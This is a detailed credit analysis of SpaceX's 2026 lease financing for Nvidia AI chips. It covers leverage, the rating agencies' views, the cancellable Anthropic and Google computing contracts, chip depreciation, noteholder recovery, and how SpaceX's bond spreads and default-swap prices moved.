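| Debt counted | Leverage on EBITDA of $9.8 billion | Leverage on EBITDA of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| June debt: $38.4 billion | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| With the $40 billion sought in October: $78.4 billion | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| With the $43.6 billion financed under the lease: $82.0 billion | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| The same, minus the $25 billion minimum cash: $57.0 billion | 5.8 | 4.1 |
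| The same, minus all cash: about zero | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses the $89.9 billion of cash and short-term securities that Fitch reported for the end of September, less the $7.7 billion that SpaceX will pay up front for the chips. This leaves $82.2 billion, almost exactly the total debt. S&P subtracts cash in this way, and its adjusted debt for SpaceX was zero in June. On S&P's measure, the lease alone would not bring SpaceX close to the leverage of 3 times at which it has promised to issue shares.

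The debt figures are fairly reliable. The June figure comes from SpaceX's quarterly report and agrees with Fitch's $38 billion for September, and the Bloomberg article confirms that S&P's adjusted figure was close to zero. The promise to issue shares and the proportion of spending that is discretionary are less certain, because they come from Cape Fear Advisors' account of an S&P presentation in August.

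Leverage of 8 is misleading because it counts all the debt for the new chips but none of the income from them, although the chips should be earning money by the time SpaceX owes the full amount. Leverage of zero is also misleading because it treats the cash as available for repaying debt, when SpaceX plans to spend most of it. If EBITDA stayed at $9.8 billion, SpaceX would reach 3 times on S&P's measure after using up about $29 billion of cash. Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that SpaceX's free cash flow could be minus $28 billion in 2026, according to Axios. At that rate, and without EBITDA growth, the cash would protect the rating for only about a year.

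Fitch's limit is stricter because it doesn't subtract cash. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Fitch could downgrade SpaceX if leverage stayed above 2.5 times, and in June it forecast 1.7 times for 2026 and 1.9 for 2027. The newsletter calculated that this left room for only $12.1 billion of extra debt, less than a third of what SpaceX wanted to borrow. But the calculation assumes that Fitch's 2027 forecast included no new debt, which now looks doubtful because Fitch said in October that it had already included the computing capacity.

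Fitch's forecast is still hard to meet with the lease included. With $82 billion of debt, SpaceX needs EBITDA of about $33 billion to keep debt at 2.5 times EBITDA, and about $43 billion to reach 1.9 times. The $43 billion is about three times the annualized second-quarter rate. Repayments in 2027 will slightly reduce the EBITDA needed, and any further borrowing will increase it.

### The argument over the ratings

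Critics focused on SpaceX's record. Advisor Perspectives points out that Moody's gave Nvidia the same Baa1 rating almost a decade ago, when Nvidia had little debt, more than $1 billion of free cash flow and 16 years as a public company. SpaceX had been public for about a week. Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB* notes that the grade put SpaceX level with Starbucks and Lowe's and two notches above Tesla. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies, an investment firm, said the agencies were giving SpaceX credit for things that had yet to happen.

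The growth implied by S&P's forecasts supports Naro's point. But a rating is supposed to be about the future, and a company's record is useful only as a guide to it. The agencies could point to a dominant launch business, fast-growing subscription income and more cash than debt. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson argued that much of the near-term spending would pay off quickly, and that SpaceX could earn upgrades if Musk achieved three quarters of his plans. S&P's decision was apparently not a formality, since its lead analyst, Naveen Sarma, called the internal debate "one of the more interesting committees" of a 20-year career at the agency.

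GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares the pressure on the agencies with the pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to debt backed by bad mortgages. It warns that they will face demands to replace ordinary tests such as free cash flow with measures that make AI companies look stronger. The comparison is weaker for SpaceX than for some other borrowers, because Moody's used an established method and all three agencies openly discussed the negative cash flow. The agencies have also been willing to rate an AI company below investment grade. Sing Tao Daily reported in October that Anthropic had received BB+, the highest junk grade.

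Buyers of the chip notes also care about how easily they could sell the notes and how far the price might fall before maturity, and even an accurate rating reveals little about either. An investor could therefore agree with every agency and still demand a high yield.

The most important disagreement for repayment is over how much SpaceX will borrow. In June, S&P forecast that debt would reach $132 billion in 2028, while the forecasts Gerut cites put it at $350 billion in 2029. Timothy Horan of the investment bank Oppenheimer expects more than $400 billion by 2031 after subtracting cash, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI*. The dates and definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. With $350 billion of debt, SpaceX would need EBITDA of $140 billion a year to stay within Fitch's limit.

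## What would repay the lenders

Holders of the chip notes need 19 quarters of rent on each batch of chips. SpaceX could pay that rent from its existing cash or from what customers pay to use its computers. If it stops paying, noteholders need the chips to sell for at least as much as the remaining debt. A slump in demand for AI computing would weaken all three sources of repayment at once.

### SpaceX's cash

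SpaceX had $51.3 billion of cash and cash equivalents on 30 September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Short-term securities bring the total to the $89.9 billion that Fitch reported. By coincidence, $51.3 billion is also the most that the leased equipment can cost, so SpaceX could have bought the chips outright.

SpaceX has other uses for its $89.9 billion in cash. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Wall Street Is Being Asked to Take Part of SpaceX’s $40 Billion* that the company spent $48.1 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of the year, and that management expects to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. That would bring the 2026 total to at least $83 billion, well above the $70 billion forecast that Gerut cited. At the fourth-quarter pace, the cash would last about seven months without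 the money SpaceX's businesses bring in. Even with that money, planned spending far exceeds the cash. Cape Fear Advisors estimated in August that SpaceX had about $430 billion to spend through 2030 and only about $75 billion that it could move freely between projects.

Noteholders care mainly about how much cash SpaceX would have left in a bad year. According to an account of S&P's rating, SpaceX has promised to hold at least $25 billion, which would pay the rent on the whole fleet for about two years. The published lease terms don't include that promise or set aside any cash for the rent, so in a crisis noteholders would compete with suppliers and other lenders for SpaceX's cash. SpaceX also mentions in its quarterly report a potential combination with Tesla, Musk's car company, which could add to the cash or drain it.

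### The Anthropic and Google contracts

SpaceX disclosed two large computing contracts around the time of its share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The two contracts make up the $75 billion that Moody's counted in SpaceX's favour.

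Lenders can't rely on most of that money, because either side can end either contract on 90 days' notice:

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Value over the full term | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| When the right to give notice begins | After an initial three months, so probably August 2026 | After 31 December 2026 |
| Fees during a 90-day notice period | About $3.75 billion | About $2.76 billion |

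The initial three-month period comes from SpaceX's amended prospectus, as quoted in *SpaceX* by robonomics. Cape Fear Advisors dates the Anthropic agreements to 3 May and gives the terms of Google's exit. Both contracts could therefore end by early April 2027, when SpaceX may have only just started paying rent on the new chips. The fees for the two notice periods total $6.5 billion, about 9% of the headline value and roughly two quarters of rent on the full fleet.

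SpaceX's reported sales backlog seems to count each contract only to the earliest date it could end. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales. Counting from July to those early end dates gives about $10.6 billion. Smaller customers and the reduced fees Google paid before October could explain most of the difference. Counting the full terms would give more than five times the reported figure.

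If SpaceX failed to deliver the promised chips by 30 September, Google could also end the agreement after a one-month grace period, or take fewer chips and pay proportionately less. It is unclear whether SpaceX met the deadline.

SpaceX apparently wanted the short notice period. It told US securities regulator staff that it had negotiated for the provision, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Musk has described the company as renting out computing power "at effectively the spot market rate", the going price for immediate use. SpaceX can cancel if rental prices rise, then charge more or take the chips back for Grok, while its customers can cancel if prices fall and pay less elsewhere. This arrangement could suit shareholders, who benefit from rising prices, but it suits noteholders less because they can receive no more than their fixed interest and principal.

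### Whether noteholders have a claim on this income

SpaceX planned to start serving both contracts with chips other than the leased Vera Rubins, which should arrive in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's agreements cover roughly 325,000 GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area, and that capacity came into use in May and June 2026. Google's chips were due by September. SpaceX could later move either customer onto the Vera Rubins, find new customers for them or use them to train Grok, but the published accounts don't name a customer for them.

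Noteholders probably have no direct claim on the customers' payments either. The published lease terms don't mention SpaceX pledging its customer contracts. In October, Cape Fear Advisors listed those contracts as one of three things that could support an investment-grade rating. After the signed terms came out, it described the lease as depending on SpaceX's own credit.

Lenders to other companies have obtained more protection. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has one loan secured by its contract with Meta and the equipment used to serve Meta. Another CoreWeave loan requires a minimum amount of contracted revenue, and only 75% of revenue from customers without an investment-grade rating counts toward that minimum. Under that rule, the $2.17 billion a month from Google and Anthropic would count as $1.86 billion, because Anthropic has no investment-grade rating.

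Customer income therefore helps noteholders only by making SpaceX better able to pay its bills. At present it helps a lot, because the two contracts bring in about $6.5 billion a quarter at full rates, twice the peak quarterly rent on the new chips. But SpaceX depends heavily on one customer. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one buyer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be about 26% of third-quarter revenue. Without that fee, the AI segment's revenue would have been about $3.8 billion, only $0.6 billion more than the peak rent, before the cost of power, staff and existing hardware.

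SpaceX's finance chief has argued that AI infrastructure pays for itself in less than a year, according to Ehsan. If that holds for a $51.3 billion fleet, the chips would earn at least four times the first year's rent, and would still cover it if rental prices fell by more than half. The Anthropic contract gives the claim some support. Its monthly fee works out to about $3,850 for each of 325,000 GPUs, or $46,000 a year, which is probably close to what some of the older chips cost with their servers and networking. But the segment lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, and in the third all of SpaceX outside connectivity made only about $0.4 billion of operating profit. Those figures include the cost of developing Grok, so they don't disprove the claim about rented chips, but noteholders are relying on the whole company.

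### How fast the chips lose value

If SpaceX defaulted, the entity could sell the chips or rent them to someone else. *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk of any asset. He argued that they stay productive for seven to eight years, while most lenders assume about four.

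A productive chip can still lose most of its value. Each new Nvidia generation does more computing for the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more. Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, you couldn't give away the previous generation, Hopper.

Rental prices in 2025 supported the joke. The H100, the main Hopper chip, rented for as much as $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and for roughly $2 to $3 in 2025. Taking $2.50 as the 2025 price, that is a fall of about 44% a year. In June 2025 Amazon cut its list price for H100 servers by 44%, less than two years after introducing them. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips were really useful for only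 two or three.

Other evidence from the same period, however, suggests that older chips can hold their rental value. CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at within 5% of the original price. The Anthropic contract, signed six months later, works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. That isn't directly comparable with the H100 prices, because the fee also covers power and buildings and the fleet probably includes newer chips. Still, Colossus opened in 2024, so Anthropic was apparently paying well for a fleet that included hardware about two years old.

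The useful lives that companies assume when depreciating equipment fall between these positions. CoreWeave moved from five years to six in 2023, citing improvements in hardware, software and data-centre design, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon went from six years to five for some of its servers in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. These figures are weaker evidence than prices, because they are management estimates and a longer life raises reported profit. Lenders have been more cautious. The CoreWeave loans that the company guarantees are repaid over about four and a half years, and the SpaceX notes over four and three-quarters.

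Resale data would settle more of this, but there is little of it because most advanced chips are still with their first owners. Dealers' asking prices for a few servers are a poor guide to what a fleet worth tens of billions would fetch. The rental evidence suggests that the balance of supply and demand matters more than age. Losses of 20% to 30% a year are reasonable to expect in ordinary conditions, but the experience of 2023 to 2025 shows that 40% or more is possible when supply catches up with demand.

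### What noteholders would recover

An ordinary loan for the full price of the chips, repaid in 60 equal monthly payments at 8.26% interest, would have about 65% of its principal outstanding after two years. If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, they would then be worth 64% of their original price, and selling them would repay nearly all of the remaining debt. If they lose 30% a year, they would be worth 49%, and selling them would repay only about three quarters of it.

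The actual lease is safer because of SpaceX's 15% payment and the faster repayment of principal in the early years. The table uses the December terms set out in Second Order by TKN. It assumes that SpaceX pays each quarter's rent in advance and defaults just before the next payment, that all the equipment loses value at the same steady rate, and that selling it costs nothing.

| Years after delivery | Debt left, % of original price | Chip value if it falls 20% a year | Falls 30% a year | Falls 40% a year |
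|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 49% | 64% | 49% | 36% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 34% | 22% |
| 4 | 13% | 41% | 24% | 13% |

On these terms, noteholders are covered as long as the chips lose no more than about 30% of their value a year. The ordinary loan would be covered only up to about 20%. If the chips lose 40% a year and there is a default after two years, noteholders would recover about 73% of their principal from the chips. If the whole fleet had been delivered, they would be owed about $25 billion and the chips would be worth about $18 billion. They could claim the remaining $7 billion or so from SpaceX, alongside its other creditors.

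The result is similar under the four-year life that most lenders assume. If the chips lose a quarter of their original price each year, they are worth 50% of that price after two years, slightly more than the debt. After three years they are worth 25%, less than the 31% still owed.

These calculations are too favourable because they treat the fall in chip prices as unrelated to the default. SpaceX is most likely to stop paying after a collapse in demand for computing, when used chips would also be cheap and few buyers would have money. A forced sale of so much equipment would push prices down further. If the chips had been losing 30% a year and the entity then had to accept a 20% discount, noteholders would recover about 80% after two years instead of nearly everything. An investor who expects gradual depreciation should see little danger in the notes, so the disagreement is about how bad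 the chip market would be if SpaceX defaulted.

The subordinated noteholders would take the first losses from any shortfall. Ehsan cites a 4 November media report of an $8.3 billion senior secured loan for banks, led by Goldman Sachs, alongside the bonds. This makes it more likely that part of the bank lending SpaceX first sought remained in the deal, although Apollo and Goldman Sachs later described the whole $44 billion as notes. If such a loan exists and ranks first, its lenders would be fully covered in every case in the table except the fourth year of the fastest decline. Even then, they would lose little or nothing if their loan had been paid down at the same pace as the rest of the debt.

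Ehsan concludes that investors bear the risk that the chips will become obsolete, because SpaceX doesn't guarantee the chips' value at the end of the lease. But the rent will have repaid investors in full by then unless SpaceX has defaulted.

### Nvidia's $500 billion financing partnership

Nvidia could also protect lenders by promising to absorb part of a fall in chip prices. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to find $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026) report in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* that special-purpose vehicles would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time against computing equipment, which they would lease to Nvidia's customers. If one customer dropped out, a vehicle could in principle lease its equipment to another.

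Huang wrote that Nvidia might support "up to 25% of an opportunity". Blake describes this as a backstop for up to 25% of residual value in some deals. What the 25% applies to could make a large difference to lenders. If a $1 billion batch of chips lost 40% of its value a year and the borrower defaulted after two years owing $492 million, the chips would be worth $360 million and lenders would be $132 million short. If Nvidia had promised to cover losses up to 25% of the original price, or $250 million, it would cover the whole shortfall. If it had agreed to bear a quarter of any loss, it would pay only $33 million.

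The SpaceX lease closely resembles the deals that Brush and colleagues describe, and it came to market within a few months, as their source predicted. Cape Fear Advisors found that four of Nvidia's six partners are in the group behind the lease, but that SpaceX's filings don't establish whether the lease is part of the partnership. No published evidence shows that Nvidia guaranteed any of this debt. A guarantee from a company with Nvidia's very high credit rating would have been a strong selling point, but the rating agencies' reported reasoning doesn't mention one. The deal most likely drew on the same investors without Nvidia's support.

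Critics call Nvidia's wider dealmaking circular. They say Nvidia uses its own money or credit to help customers buy its chips, then reports the purchases as sales, making demand look stronger than it is. Shortly before the partnership, Nvidia was in talks to backstop as much as $250 billion of OpenAI's leasing and to finance $350 billion of its chip purchases, according to Brush and colleagues. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, told them that the partnership in effect made Nvidia's products cheaper without cutting their price, and made future demand more sensitive to credit conditions.

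Nvidia replies that outsiders provide the money and judge the risk. Huang said that all $500 billion would be third-party capital, and in the partners' announcement, published by Brookfield, Nvidia presented the investment firms as underwriting AI infrastructure independently. This is a good answer where Nvidia gives no guarantee, because an insurer that could lose its whole investment has good reason to check whether the chips will earn back their cost, but it is weaker where Nvidia absorbs the first losses. If Nvidia supported a quarter of the $500 billion, it would be exposed to $125 billion.

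The noteholders' money in the SpaceX deal appears to be independent in this sense, but some of the demand for SpaceX's computing is less so. Nvidia owns SpaceX shares, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, SpaceX's largest computing customer. Google is both a customer and a longstanding shareholder of SpaceX. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore pass through Anthropic to SpaceX and return to Nvidia as payment for chips. But Nvidia has invested too little to account for most of Anthropic's $15 billion a year in fees, and Anthropic has paying customers of its own. The danger for noteholders is that these companies would get into trouble together. If investors stopped funding AI developers, Anthropic could give SpaceX 90 days' notice while the price of used chips was falling.

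## How SpaceX's existing bonds traded

SpaceX's June bonds had been trading for more than three months before investors were asked to fund its chips. The bonds are unsecured debt of SpaceX itself, so changes in their spread help show how much of the high rate on the chip notes came from investors seeing the company as a greater credit risk.

### The June sale

SpaceX (2026) announced on 23 June that it had priced $25 billion of unsecured bonds in five tranches. A bond's coupon is the fixed interest rate on its face value and roughly equals its yield when it is first issued.

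| Maturity | Amount | Coupon | Opening spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 (5 years) | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | – |
| 2033 (7 years) | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | – |
| 2036 (10 years) | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 1.40 points |
| 2046 (20 years) | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | – |
| 2056 (30 years) | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | 1.75 points |

The announcement lists coupons but no spreads, so the two spreads in the table come from press reports. Subtracting them from the coupons gives yields of about 4.5% on ten-year Treasuries and 4.9% on thirty-year Treasuries. Investors could therefore have earned nearly three quarters of the 6.65% top yield by lending to the US government.

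Most of the money from the June bond sale replaced older debt. In March, while preparing to go public, SpaceX had taken out a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that covers a company until it can arrange something longer, according to Axios. SpaceX had already used that loan to retire about $17.5 billion of expensive junk debt inherited from X and xAI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. Repaying the bridge loan left at most $5 billion of new money, whereas nearly all of the autumn chip financing was additional debt. An investor could easily have been comfortable with the first deal and uneasy about the second.

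The sellers began with a spread of about 1.65 percentage points on the 10-year bonds and cut it by a quarter of a point as orders came in, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). They also cut the spread on the 30-year bonds from about 2 points to 1.75. SpaceX increased the sale from the $20 billion it first sought.

Orders peaked at about $89 billion, the figure reported in headlines. They had fallen to $73 billion by the time the sellers fixed the price, according to a Bloomberg article in Treasury & Risk (2026). This was 2.9 times the amount sold, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade sales in 2026. Some investors evidently wanted the bonds at the first spread but not at the final one. Demand was strongest for the five-year bonds and weakest for the 20-year and 30-year ones.

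SpaceX still paid more than its rating would suggest. The 10-year spread was about 0.4 percentage points above the average for BBB debt and, according to Quartz, roughly half a point above the spread on 10-year bonds from Intel, which has a similar rating. SpaceX had $100.8 billion of cash at the time, four times the size of the sale, so buyers can't have been worried about the next year or two. Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management had a better explanation, that bondholders have to be paid for the risk because they don't share in the company's gains as shareholders do.

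### From June to November

SpaceX's longest-dated bonds have the best-documented trading history. The table shows their spread alongside the yearly cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default for five years.

| Date | Spread on the 2056 bonds | Five-year default insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June, pricing | 1.75 points | About 1.10 points when trading began that week |
| 26 June | Up to 2.03 points | – |
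| 6 October, first report of the chip financing | 2.27 points | – |
| 7 October | 2.36 points | 1.94 points, then a record |
| 5 November, stock sell-off | – | A new record, so above 1.94 points |

The bonds weakened almost immediately. A large dealer quoted the 2056 bonds at a spread as much as 0.28 percentage points wider than at issue, according to a Bloomberg report of 26 June (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Traders couldn't recall another recent deal that had widened so sharply. The spread was back to about what the sellers had offered before orders came in, which suggests that fewer investors wanted to keep the bonds at the final price than the order book had indicated.

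Buyers had a paper loss of about $305 million relative to Treasuries, or 1.2% of the amount sold, by late on 25 June, the day before they were due to pay for the bonds. Spreads over Treasuries would need to widen by only about 0.17 percentage points across all five tranches to produce that loss, so the quote for the 2056 bonds overstates the fall in the issue as a whole.

Traders blamed the selling on "fast-money" investors, who had bought the bonds to resell them quickly for a profit. Hedge funds adjusting their short positions (bets on a falling price) may have added to it. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, also pointed to the enlarged sale, the $600 billion fall in SpaceX's market value since its listing, and investors' difficulty in pricing such an unusual company.

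If short-term sellers had been the main cause of the June move, the spread should have narrowed once they had gone, but it was even wider on 6 October. At least part of the move therefore seems to reflect a lasting judgement that the bonds had been too expensive.

The spread widened by another 0.09 points in a day on news of the chip financing, reaching 2.36 points on 7 October, according to MarketAxess trading data cited in 张's *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧*. It had widened by 0.61 points since the sale, 0.52 of them before the Financial Times reported the talks. Unless word had leaked well in advance, the request for $40 billion explains only about a seventh of that widening. Investors already thought less of SpaceX's credit, or wanted a higher return for holding its debt, when Apollo began looking for buyers.

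The change was expensive for investors who bought in June. If Treasury yields had stayed the same, a 0.61-point increase in yield would have cut the price of a 2056 bond from $100 to about $92.60, a loss of more than a year's interest. The same increase would have cut the price of a five-year bond by only about $2.60, because its holder is locked into the old rate for much less time.

### What default insurance adds

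A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Insuring $1 million of SpaceX's debt for five years cost about $11,000 a year in June and $19,400 a year on 7 October.

These fees rose by about three quarters in less than four months. The rule for turning spreads into default risk also works for them. Assuming a 40% recovery, the highest chance of default they imply rose from about 1.8% to 3.2% a year, or from about 9% to 15% over five years.

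This rise is larger than the one in the 2056 bonds' spread, and some of it may have had little to do with SpaceX. A banker whom 张 quotes said that everyone was looking for ways to hedge against trouble in AI investments. A fund that owns shares in several AI companies might buy insurance on SpaceX because it expects the fee to rise in any AI slump, even if it considers a SpaceX default very unlikely. In a small market, such buying can push up the fee.

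Swaps are also an imperfect substitute for bond spreads. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that the gap between the two measures for Oracle ranged from 50 basis points in one direction to 18 in the other. That 68-point range is more than the spread on SpaceX's 2056 bonds widened between June and October. A rise in the cost of swaps is good evidence that investors had become more nervous, but it can't be used to estimate a missing bond spread to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

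Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record during the credit sell-off of 5 November, when investors feared tighter AI regulation. Observers also warned that the Democrats' election victory could bring more scrutiny of Musk and obstruct a merger between SpaceX and Tesla. These political risks are not direct consequences of the chip lease, which limits what the November evidence can establish about how investors viewed the financing.

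Much less is documented about how the bonds traded around the most informative events, the lease filing of 26 October and the pricing of the chip notes on 19 and 20 November. The record is not detailed enough to tell whether the final terms reassured investors. The evidence that SpaceX's credit had weakened before the deal is therefore stronger than any evidence of how the deal changed it.

### Whether the bonds traded like junk

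In October the Financial Times said that SpaceX's bonds already traded like junk. The spread reported that week was 2.36 percentage points on the 2056 bonds, and 张's account of the market gives no junk-bond index for comparison. Whether the description is fair depends on which junk bonds they are compared with.

For most of 2025, the average spread was about 2 percentage points or slightly less on BB bonds, the highest-rated junk bonds, and about 3 points on all junk bonds. By comparison, the 2056 bonds paid more than a typical BB bond and clearly less than the average junk bond. If BB spreads had widened by October 2026, SpaceX would look less like a junk borrower than this comparison suggests.

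The comparison also mixes maturities. Few junk bonds last 30 years, and most in the indexes have less than ten years left. Investors usually want a larger spread for lending to the same company for longer, because more can go wrong. In June, SpaceX paid 0.35 points more to borrow for 30 years than for ten. If that difference had stayed the same, its 10-year spread on 7 October would have been about 2 points. Five-year default insurance, whose term is closer to the typical maturity of junk bonds, cost 1.94 points.

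Both adjusted figures are near the usual BB level, so the claim is roughly right if "junk" means the safest part of the junk market. Investors were pricing SpaceX perhaps two or three steps below its agency ratings, but not like the weaker companies in the rest of that market. Comparing its 30-year spread with a general junk index would make its position look worse than it was.

### What one bond can show

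The spread on the 2056 bonds had widened by 0.61 points by 7 October, less than three weeks before Hoffman wrote. That is much less than the gap of about 2.1 points that Hoffman found between the top yields on the June bonds and the chip debt.

The second comparison is cleaner because it uses the same bond on both dates, so differences in borrower, coupon, ranking or maturity date can't explain the change in spread. The chip debt differs from the June bonds in nearly all of these respects. A worse view of SpaceX could explain the whole gap only if investors lost more than twice as much confidence in those three weeks as in the previous three and a half months. That is unlikely, although a subordinated tranche would react more strongly than an ordinary bond to the same bad news.

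Using the spread also removes most of the effect of Treasury yields. A half-point rise in those yields would cut the price of the 2056 bonds by about 6% even if investors' view of SpaceX stayed the same.

Thin trading is harder to correct for. Corporate bonds trade through dealers and electronic platforms, often in small amounts, and only $3.5 billion of the 2056 bonds exist. The June figure was one dealer's widest quote and the October figure came from MarketAxess, so the 0.24-point increase between 26 June and 6 October may partly reflect the change of source. The increase since the sale is more reliable because it starts from the price all the buyers paid.

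Investors may also have been reacting to how much SpaceX would borrow, without thinking it much more likely to default. According to Fortune (2026), JPMorgan estimated that the company would raise $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030, 15 times the amount of the June sale. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company, and those that expect to be offered far more SpaceX debt later have little reason to reach that limit now at a low spread.

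More borrowing can also reduce how much existing bondholders recover in a default. The June bonds rank equally with SpaceX's other senior unsecured debt, so the lessor's claim for any shortfall on the chips would leave less for the June bondholders. The spread on the June bonds could therefore widen even if investors thought a default no more likely.

Index funds keep spreads lower than they would otherwise be, because a fund that tracks an investment-grade index has to buy the bonds in it whatever its managers think of the borrowers. SpaceX sold the June bonds to large institutions under Rule 144A, an exemption from public registration, and some indexes exclude such bonds unless the company has agreed to register them later. SpaceX did not mention such an agreement in its announcement, so index funds may have bought less of its debt than that of other large technology companies. That could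 explain part of the extra spread SpaceX paid over Intel.

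## What the chip debt cost

Investors who bought the largest tranche of the chip notes on 19 November got a yield of 8.26%, compared with 5.35% on SpaceX's five-year bonds in June. Less than a third of that difference comes from investors seeing SpaceX as a riskier borrower, as measured by its existing bonds and default insurance in early October.

### From price talk to final yield

The October figures come from two articles by Semafor, a news site. The final yields come from *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), a report by 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency.

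| Date | Part of the financing | Yield or rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | A safer piece, backed by some of the chips | About 7.75% expected |
| 22 October | The lowest-rated piece | About 8.3% expected |
| 26 October | The most expensive slice | Up to 8.75% |
| 19 November | A2 notes, $4.37 billion, due 2031 | 7.666% |
| 19 November | A3 notes, about $25.2 billion | 8.259% |
| 1 December | The whole lease, on average | About 8.28% |

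The two November yields are within a tenth of a percentage point of those DiMauro and Hoffman reported four weeks earlier, so the A2 notes are probably the "safer" piece and the A3 notes the "lowest-rated" one. The yields changed surprisingly little, given that AI shares and debt sold off sharply in early November. According to Sing Tao Daily, investors had promised before the 19th to buy most of the notes, so the sellers may have largely settled the price with them in October.

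The 0.59-point gap between the two tranches also suggests that A2 and A3 are class names, not credit ratings. One step within the single-A grades usually accounts for about a tenth of a point or less. Differences in ranking, repayment date and size could easily account for more.

The final yield on the subordinated notes is not public, but it can be estimated from the average lease rate of 8.28%. The A2 and A3 notes total $29.6 billion and cost 8.17% on average. If the lessor passes on its interest costs without adding fees, the remaining $14 billion must cost about 8.5% for the full $43.6 billion to average 8.28%.

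That $14 billion probably includes cheaper debt as well as the subordinated notes. 财联社 reports that the package contains a syndicated loan (one shared by several lenders), which could be the $8.3 billion bank loan reported on 4 November. The loan's rate isn't public either. If it was the same as the rate on the A2 notes, the remaining $5.7 billion would have to cost about 9.7%. The subordinated notes may then have been more expensive than the 8.75% reported in October, although any fees included in the lease rate would lower this estimate.

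### Testing the 200-basis-point premium

Hoffman arrived at a 2-percentage-point premium for AI fears by comparing the chip debt with SpaceX's 30-year June bonds. The chip notes mature in about five years, so SpaceX's five-year bonds are a much better match. Those opened at about 1.06 percentage points over Treasuries, according to Connect CRE, a property news site.

The A2 notes yielded 2.90 percentage points more than Treasuries, so the matching Treasury yield was about 4.77%. The yield on the A3 notes was about 3.5 points above that same Treasury yield.

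| Debt | Yield | Matching Treasury yield | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| June bonds, 30 years | 6.65% | 4.90% | 1.75 points |
| June bonds, 5 years | 5.35% | 4.29% | 1.06 points |
| A2 notes | 7.67% | 4.77% | 2.90 points |
| A3 notes | 8.26% | About 4.8% | About 3.5 points |

Compared with the five-year bonds, the A2 notes carry a premium of about 1.8 percentage points and the A3 notes about 2.4 points. A slice yielding 8.75% would carry about 2.9 points. So the headline figure of 2 points (200 basis points) is too low for most of the debt. Hoffman's comparison overstates the premium by ignoring the rise in Treasury yields since June. But using the 30-year bonds understates the premium by a larger amount, because SpaceX had to pay extra in June to borrow for that long.

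Even the five-year bonds are slightly too long for a close comparison with the chip notes, because SpaceX repays all of the bonds' principal on the last day, while chip noteholders get some back every quarter. On an ordinary five-year loan at 8.26% with equal monthly payments, the average dollar of principal is outstanding for about 2.7 years. Under the signed lease, that average is about 2.5 years from delivery, or roughly three years from the November sale.

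SpaceX has no three-year bond, but the spreads on its June bonds allow a rough estimate of what the spread on one would be. The spread fell from 1.40 points at ten years to 1.06 at five, or about 0.07 points per year. At that rate, it would be about 0.9 points at three years, which raises the premium on the A3 notes to about 2.6 points. Investors also seemed to prefer SpaceX's shorter debt. In the first days of trading, according to Connect CRE, the spread on the five-year bonds widened by only 0.06 points, while the ten-year spread rose from 1.40 points to more than 1.60. The short life of the chip notes should therefore have lowered SpaceX's borrowing cost.

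A larger premium doesn't mean Hoffman was right about the cause. Part of the 2.9-point rise, from 5.35% to 8.26%, has an identifiable source.

| Source of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher Treasury yields | About 0.5 |
| SpaceX's credit looking worse by 7 October | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.6 to 1.8 |

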